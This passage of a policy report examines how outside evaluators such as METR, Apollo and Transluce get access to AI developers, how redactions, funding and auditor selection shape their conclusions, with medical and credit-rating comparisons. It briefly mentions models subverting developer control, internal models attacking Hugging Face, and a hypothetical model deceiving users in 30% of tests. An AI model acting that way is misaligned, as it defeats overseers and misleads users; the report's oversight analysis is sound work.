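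| METR at Anthropic, top tier (from October) | Six staff; similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Ongoing | None | Narrow, predefined categories; no veto | Yes, and METR may dispute them | – |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | – | – | Redaction, but no approval needed | Yes, and the evaluator may dispute them | – |
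| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | – | – | Anthropic must approve publication | – | – |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts; no queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data | Six days on site | METR: none | – | – | – |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | One researcher each; internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August | METR: none | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact sensitive information | No | – |
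| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff; agreed claims, models and periods; employees OpenAI selects | Four months | – | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes | – |
| METR at OpenAI (November agreement) | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one large run | – | None | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affect conclusions | OpenAI approves staff; disputes can go to executives and a board committee |
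| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | – | – | – | – | – |

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI differs from those of the other three evaluators. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but a regulator counting independent assessments of OpenAI should probably exclude it and count three rather than four.

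### Scope, time and interviews

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. Apollo will check the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert, that strong tests fail to provoke subversion, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Precise claims are useful because an evaluator can find them false. But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so it would need OpenAI's permission to follow up a clue to anything else.

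In METR's case, OpenAI chose the training run to be evaluated, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR could therefore miss a problem in another run even if nobody concealed a document. OpenAI's choice of its largest run counts in its favour, since that is a likely place for new kinds of misbehaviour to appear.

Summaries can easily leave out the scope of an assessment. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. A minister who hears that outside experts are "assessing the safety of OpenAI's models" may assume they are also looking at biological weapons. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but in the lowest tier, where the company must approve publication.

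The time outside evaluators spend on this work varies widely. METR's pilot at Anthropic took about three person-weeks, and the monitoring pilot at OpenAI took about six. If all six Apollo researchers work full time for four months, they will put in roughly 100 person-weeks. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, so it will probably lose some working days to the holidays. Under their agreement, Transluce and OpenAI expect a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

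Evaluators also learn different things from different employees. An engineer who designed a monitoring system can explain how it should work, while a colleague who handles its alerts may know how often people ignore them. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest candidates. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of staff in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots." A developer that chooses the interviewees can leave blind spots in place, even if it chooses them for their expertise and has nothing to hide.

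### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a safety check during part of a training run, Apollo could not publish that based only on her account.

If the engineer approached Apollo herself and OpenAI has not approved her for interviews, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. She may then decide to say nothing more. If OpenAI has approved her, Apollo can hear her account and then look for proof elsewhere, perhaps in the training records if the agreement covers them. If it finds proof, Apollo can report that the team switched off the check, subject to OpenAI's redactions.

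Without proof, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement of the facts. Apollo can publish if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not publish the engineer's account.

There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember, speculate and repeat gossip, and a careless remark in conversation could end up in the news. A formal statement also commits the company, which could not later attribute a false statement to an engineer's mistake.

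But the rule works worst when staff tell an evaluator what it most needs to learn from them, which is what managers don't know or would rather not confirm. Apollo also reveals what it has heard when it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If few employees may talk to Apollo, OpenAI could often guess who said it, and a sensible employee will consider that before speaking. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors can ask to talk to people it has not already approved and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. That answers the complaint that Apollo can never use what it hears, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant either request.

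In the example, a briefing might state that "Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI switched off safety checks." This would accurately describe what Apollo could publish. A careful writer would add that OpenAI had declined to attest to an employee's statement about this, if Apollo's report was specific enough to show what the refusal concerned.

### The results Transluce cannot publish

Transluce will test at least one model that is used only inside OpenAI, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results related to such models. Suppose a released model deceives its user in 3% of tests and an internal one does so in 30%. Transluce would include both figures in its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but only the 3% figure could appear in the public version.

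The public version would contain nothing false, and a civil servant could faithfully summarise it as "independent testers found little deception in OpenAI's models". But OpenAI's staff might be working every day with the model that scored 30%, and the risks from internal use depend on models like it. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce mentions this right in connection with redactions and does not say whether it also applies to the ban on publishing results about internal models. It would be hard to use the right in that case without breaking the ban, because "our conclusions would have been more worrying" is itself a result about the internal model. Transluce also does not explain in its announcement what happens to the results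 if OpenAI later releases the model.

METR's study at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish a conclusion based partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported that the company was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. According to Infobae, METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic let METR publish the combined estimate. OpenAI presumably does not want rivals to learn how well its next model works, but it could have offered Transluce a similar arrangement.

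### The evidence missing from METR's November report

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and estimated very tentatively that using AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

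Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Outsiders cannot try alternative analyses because they do not have the data. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic does not seem to have used the redactions to hide an unwelcome conclusion. The published finding is alarming, and it appeared less than two months after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. It is also flattering, because faster progress appeals to investors and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder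 to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

The argument has some merit, but it also means that the better the evidence explains why AI progress is speeding up, the stronger the case for withholding it. Regulators may therefore receive a conclusion about a serious risk with no public way to check it.

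METR at least showed readers how much was missing by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could assure readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted.

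Readers can judge roughly how far to trust the published evidence in either report, but not in the summary of OpenAI's monitoring pilot, because METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently. An evaluator's silence about redactions is mildly reassuring only if the evaluator may reveal that the developer removed something important. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

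### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". When the company announced its agreements in November, many AI safety researchers complained that they fell far short of this. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz was glad to see credible organisations doing valuable work, but concluded that the terms did not meet the promise and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable.

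OpenAI replied that it was giving outsiders deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable reply for a first phase, but it does not show that the company has done what Altman promised. Transluce, which has every reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its own access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access, and that statement is nearly conclusive evidence about its pilot. Apollo's list of approved interviewees makes it hard to defend describing its access as employee-like, too.

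"Employee-like" could refer to almost any employee, and few people in a large company can see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more precise comparison with staff who carry out similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to this. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, except for the excluded categories, Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

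It isn't clear how much evaluators would learn from access to Slack. METR's study at Anthropic considered informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. OpenAI could also reasonably object that a Slack account would show an evaluator much that has nothing to do with safety. The best argument for access is that casual messages can reveal problems the evaluator would not have known to ask about and could then check in other records.

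OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well be meeting the Accord, which requires much less than the pledge. An official who reads that "OpenAI is honouring its commitment to outside evaluation" would need to know which commitment the writer means.

### Why developers set limits

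AI companies worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues divide these secrets into explicit knowledge, such as details of how a company develops its models, and tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a problem. A company can keep documents on its premises, but evaluators who learn how its engineers think retain that knowledge when they leave. People who work on site may also overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their assessment.

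One way to protect trade secrets is a cooling-off period during which evaluators cannot join a competitor. With a strict enough rule, evaluators might even pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. Charnock and colleagues cite American bank supervision, where certain senior examiners cannot take paid work for a year from a bank they have supervised. But that rule mainly protects the examiner's independence. To protect its trade secrets, an AI company would need a rule that covers its competitors.

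Security is a stronger reason for controlling how evaluators work than for limiting what they see. Remote access can require a company to send credentials over the internet, where attackers might steal them. An evaluator who uses a company computer in a locked room can inspect more sensitive material at less risk. A full description of a flaw in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it, so security justifies leaving some details out of public reports, but it doesn't justify hiding that the flaw existed or how serious it was.

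The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, such as figures on computing power. Anthropic considers these figures commercially sensitive, but METR needed them to judge whether the company was progressing faster because of AI or because it had bought more chips. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

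Companies also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the release of an evaluator's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes risks that its less scrupulous competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass a company would not reassure anyone.

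### Better terms, and their limits

A contract can limit redactions to a list of narrow categories, as Anthropic's agreement with METR's embedded team does. This is better than letting the developer remove anything non-public, which would cover nearly everything in an assessment of internal systems. But the protection depends on how narrow the categories are. If the list includes "training information", a developer could remove most of what METR lost in November without breaking the agreement. The contract should also specify who decides whether a sentence falls into a category.

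OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an internal system nearly always contains something confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore probably more useful than the promise. Charnock and colleagues recommend both protections, and want the evaluator to keep editorial control over the wording and conclusions.

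Sending the full report to a board committee ensures that someone with authority over the company reads the findings that the public cannot. The OpenAI committee that will receive Transluce's report can also hear disputes about access and redactions, and Transluce can approach it directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of the foundation's board and does not answer to the public. What the committee learns also does not automatically reach a regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers write these summaries themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else fails.

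Publishing what an evaluator requested and what the developer refused takes little effort and seems worth doing more often. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This gives the developer a reason not to refuse and shows a regulator what to ask about. But the record can also mislead, because an evaluator can't request a document it doesn't know exists, and one that wants to be invited back may avoid requests it expects the company to refuse. A long list of approvals could consist mostly of trivial items, so the reasons for each refusal matter more than the number of requests approved or refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give those reasons to the evaluator.

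Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If several evaluators use the same standard, a regulator can see differences between assessments that would otherwise look alike. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can still refuse access. The evaluator can then decline the work, or do it and disclose the shortfall, as SecureBio did when it got four days with OpenAI's Astra. Declining protects the evaluator's reputation but leaves the public with only the developer's account.

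OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This kind of approval is easier to defend than it looks. Countries have to consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets, and few people dismiss nuclear inspections for that reason. A company could use its approval power to quietly reject its sharpest critics, but publishing the number of rejections and the reason for each would make that much harder.

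A developer that controls timing could undo most of these protections. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. If a developer hosted ten assessments and withdrew from the three that went badly, the public would see only seven favourable reports, even though each was honest. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, which would give the developer less control over timing. A simpler safeguard is to announce an assessment and its terms before the work begins, as Transluce did, so that people will notice if the report never appears.

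## Who pays for evaluations, and what funding does to conclusions

An evaluator who is free to publish everything still needs money, computing power and a model to test, and whoever provides them may care about the result. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* makes a preliminary attempt to identify these providers by matching every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card.

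The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments recurred among the funders, and funding was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. This concentration isn't evidence of bias, because a large foundation that makes many grants will recur even if it never tries to influence a result.

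The study can only count what evaluators and funders disclose. METR, for example, treats some information about its funding and its relationships with developers as confidential. Under a policy METR (2026) described in February, staff assign such information to one of six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The study also starts from system cards, so it would miss an evaluation that a developer commissioned and then left out of its card, which is the kind a regulator would most like to know about. It links funding to evaluators but does not show whether that funding affects their conclusions.

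Some of the concentration is visible in the organisations' own records. The Packard Foundation helped pay for the virus trial and also supports METR. Sentinel Bio, another funder of the trial, has given money to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* names nine donors, but one of them, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has provided about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of all the donations whose size Epoch publishes. That total includes $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch omits gifts under $70,000 and also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower.

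### What refusing a fee leaves in place

A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer, who can hire someone else next time. METR and Transluce refuse such fees, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing the developer's own model are hard to object to, since nobody can test a model without running it, but those for general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them.

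Evaluators may also own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will come from these companies and that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. For example, an engineer who left OpenAI with $2 million in unsold shares and now assesses the company could lose more from one damaging report than she earns in several years. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a stake in the industry's growth but much less reason to favour any one company.

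Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Evaluators and AI companies do compete for the same staff. METR's *Careers* page, for example, offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". It's less clear how the prospect of such a job affects an evaluator's conclusions. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may not want to embarrass it, but finding a flaw that Anthropic's own staff missed would also help them get hired.

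Some evaluators have other business with developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. Such a company could write test questions that resemble the data it sold, and its client's models would score well without anyone falsifying results. It could also truthfully state that it charged nothing for the evaluation.

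An evaluator that gives up all of these benefits still needs an invitation from the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or only gives them access. Even if METR bought its own tokens, it would still need OpenAI's permission to inspect a training run.

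Evaluators can tighten their funding rules over time. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

### Donors also have a stake

Evaluators who turn down developers' money usually depend on philanthropy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for instance, announced that donors had committed about $38 million to a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. These donors don't sell AI models, but many have views about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it.

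When Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for evaluation research, it said it was interested because evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. That role was to support "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take specified precautions if a model reaches a specified level of capability, and other forms of governance that depend on accurate evaluations. A funder with that view has good reason to want evaluations to be accurate, but it also has a reason to want them to matter in governance.

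Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with ostensibly independent policy groups that campaign for evaluation rules, so the campaigners are in effect seeking work for their sister organisations. He gives no figures, and a foundation can sincerely believe that evaluations are useful and that the law should require them. But the shared funding gives opponents of regulation an easy way to dismiss even sound results that they find uncomfortable.

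Philanthropic money also pays for evidence that goes directly to a regulator. Founders Pledge reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for evaluations of manipulation by AI models, which Apart is carrying out for the EU AI Office before the Office's new enforcement powers take effect. Another grant pays for evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the Office's consortium on the same subject. The Office gets tests it might otherwise lack, but a private donor has helped decide who produces them.

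A donor can bias the evidence through its choice of whom to fund, without asking anyone to change their findings. Suppose 20 competent evaluators look at the same ambiguous results, and ten find them alarming while ten find them reassuring. If a foundation funds eight of the first ten and two of the second, 80% of the reports it pays for will be alarming, even though every evaluator is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes selective funding of this kind by companies, and stresses that it implies no misconduct by the researchers. Companies can also fund good research on a different question. For example, the tobacco industry promoted studies of the link between asbestos and lung cancer, which is real and important, but the studies also drew attention away from cigarettes.

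The biases introduced by developers' money and worried donors' money may not cancel out. Leicht argues that evaluators and developers can both gain from a dramatic finding. But the virus trial had funding from both sides and published an undramatic main result, so donors don't always get the result one might expect them to want.

Philanthropic funders can also share a developer's financial interests. A charity that receives AI shares, or expects gifts from people who own them, gains financially when AI companies do well. METR's ban on donations from AI developers' current employees addresses the most direct form of this conflict, but such a ban does not cover grants from a foundation whose endowment holds the same shares.

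The way donors structure grants can also weaken evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks at AI evaluation in African settings, finds that project grants can pay for excellent individual evaluations but are a poor way to sustain an organisation that follows models across updates. An evaluator whose grant ends in six months also has to think about what the next funder will find interesting.

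### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had set a record on the test. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped fund it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

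Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, noted that the version of Epoch's paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. This was a partial disclosure, but Epoch did not say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions until January 2025. By then the matter had become a public dispute, which Meyer (2025) covered for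 Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI was funding it. A contractor on the project wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors probably believed only Epoch would hold the problems and run the test. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

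None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used them for validation, that is, to check how well its models were doing. Validation alone can inflate a score. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 250 problems, each version would solve 25% on average, and their chance errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 29% by luck. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, it overstates the model's ability by about four points, even if it never trained on the problems.

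Epoch's main technical remedy was the set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its explanation, so the set could not have been used to check the original o3 result. It is a useful but limited safeguard for later models. OpenAI still sees the questions and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the set would reveal gross cheating more reliably than a modest advantage.

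Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. It still works with OpenAI, and its funding page now lists its work for developers, including two FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data.

### The measured effect in medicine

Most clinical trials declare who paid for them, which has helped medical researchers study the effect of sponsorship for decades. The best overall estimate of that effect is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that produces reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical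 Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

Systematic reviews combine the results of many studies. Hansen and colleagues' 2019 Cochrane paper, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, compares reviews whose authors or funders had financial ties to drug or device companies with reviews that had no such ties.

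| What the researchers compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies: results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 papers |
| Studies: conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 papers |
| Studies: conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 papers |
| Studies: satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 papers |
| Systematic reviews: results favour the product | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.14 | 1 study of 124 reviews |
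| Systematic reviews: conclusions favour the product | 1.98 | 1.26 to 3.11 | 7 studies of 411 reviews |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could say very little about reported harms because only four papers had compared them.

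Reviewers normally check a trial for "risk of bias" by asking whether the researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, kept people blind to the treatment, followed patients to the end and reported all the planned outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of these checks, and better on blinding.

Checks on how a trial was run miss much of what a sponsor can influence. A company could run a trial that passes every check but still misleads because it compares the new drug with too low a dose of a rival drug. A check for missing outcomes within a trial also can't detect a whole trial that nobody published. Lundh and colleagues say sponsors can influence a study in ways that include the framing of the question, the design and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor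 of sponsors' products* (2017).

Part of the gap may reflect companies' skill at picking drugs that work, rather than bias. Better drugs would produce better trial results, but they would not explain why conclusions matched the results less closely in sponsored studies than in others.

The findings on systematic reviews are the most relevant to readers of summaries. Reviews with financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions, but the researchers found no clear difference in the underlying results. The evidence on results is thin, so a difference may exist. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if money mostly affected how people describe evidence.

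Animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, show the same separation. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. But 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a gap that chance could just about explain. Perhaps a company wants cautious estimates when deciding whether to pay for human trials, but favourable conclusions when it publishes. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position.

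Odds ratios can make the effect of sponsorship look larger than it is. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. It reported this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9. A reader could take that to mean "almost three times as likely", but the risk ratio from the same counts is 1.15.

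### No such estimate exists for AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether the source of funding changes the conclusions of AI evaluations. Among the nearest studies, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares how often other researchers cite papers, but not what the papers conclude. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 developer reports with 248 outside sources and finds the developers' reporting on social impacts sparse and often superficial, but it groups evaluations by who did them, not by who paid for them.

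It would be wrong to apply the 1.27 to AI. Drug companies nearly always want their drug to look effective and safe, whereas a high score on a hacking test helps an AI developer's reputation but weakens its safety case. Researchers would have to decide which results count as favourable, ideally before seeing them and without knowing who paid.

Such a study might be feasible. If 60% of independently funded evaluations reached favourable conclusions, researchers would need about 130 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of Cochrane's. The system cards in the funder study cite more than that from outside evaluators alone. But evaluations by the same organisation, or of the same model, are not independent of each other, so researchers would need considerably more. They would also need funding statements, which many evaluators don't publish.

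Until someone does this work, the medical evidence is a good reason to take sponsorship seriously and to read an evaluator's results separately from its conclusions, but it does not justify discounting any particular AI evaluation by a specific amount.

### Disclosure, recusal and pooled funds

Disclosure takes little effort, and nothing else on this list works without it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" covering their possible conflicts of interest. To be useful, the statement would need to cover free tokens, shares and data access as well as fees. The FrontierMath paper's acknowledgement of OpenAI was accurate but left out almost all the information readers needed.

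Researchers also often fail to disclose industry involvement. TranspariMED (2017) cites Lundh and colleagues' complaint that medical journals often don't effectively enforce their own rules on disclosing a sponsor's role. In AI policy, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on evidence-based regulation did not disclose for-profit industry affiliations held by five of its 17 authors.

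Even full disclosure leaves the bias in place. Most of the drug trials that Lundh and colleagues examined disclosed their funding, yet the sponsored ones still reached more favourable conclusions. Among the most-cited industry trials, those with full protocols available favoured the sponsor about as often as those without (90% and 84%). Disclosure may even make the problem worse, because an evaluator who has declared an interest may feel freer to act on it, and an official may take the declaration as a sign of honesty and scrutinise the findings less. The official must also guess how far to discount the findings, because nobody can tell her the right amount.

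Recusal removes the conflicted person from the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover recusal and pay that depends on results, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Recusal is difficult because the field is small. METR lists 27 technical staff, and a strict rule against assessing a former employer could exclude the people who best understand that employer's systems. One compromise would be to let them explain how the systems work but not help draw the conclusions.

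A ban on evaluators holding shares in the companies they assess seems easier to defend. It costs the public nothing, and evaluators can sell their shares. Those who aren't yet allowed to sell should stay off assessments of that company until they can. The ban would not need to cover diversified funds, because an evaluator who holds them has little to gain from flattering one developer.

Recusal rules and bans on owning shares apply to individuals, so an evaluation organization could follow both and still depend on one developer for most of its income. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion, nearly three times METR's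 share of the 2024 donation. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

A pooled fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next fee, but it would not remove interests that the companies share, such as lenient rules about who qualifies as an assessor and which tests count. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but they would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, get it started. Companies could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad year. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and a government could collect it without letting the companies choose the assessors. Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits compulsory, but Charnock and colleagues note that it has each large developer retain its own auditor.

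## How auditors are chosen, paid and checked

Illinois, like the White House Accord, leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, who may lose the client for reporting bad news. Even if auditors ignore that pressure and report what they sincerely believe, the developer's choice can bias the result. Suppose a model's test results are ambiguous and 30% of competent auditors would clear it. If the developer sounds out five of them before signing a contract, the chance of finding at least one who would clear the model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If someone else picked the auditor at random, the chance of clearance would be 30%.

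Credit ratings failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank went to another agency that would give it, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government had certified the agencies, but an agency that refused to give the grade lost business immediately, while penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

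Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that link lenient credit ratings to rating agencies' financial interests. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study could rule out every other explanation, which makes Duflo and colleagues' own experiment especially useful.

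### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The experiment ran for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the cooperation of the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules already included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

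These safeguards did not stop auditors from making up results. Plants that reported paying for an audit under the old system paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%.

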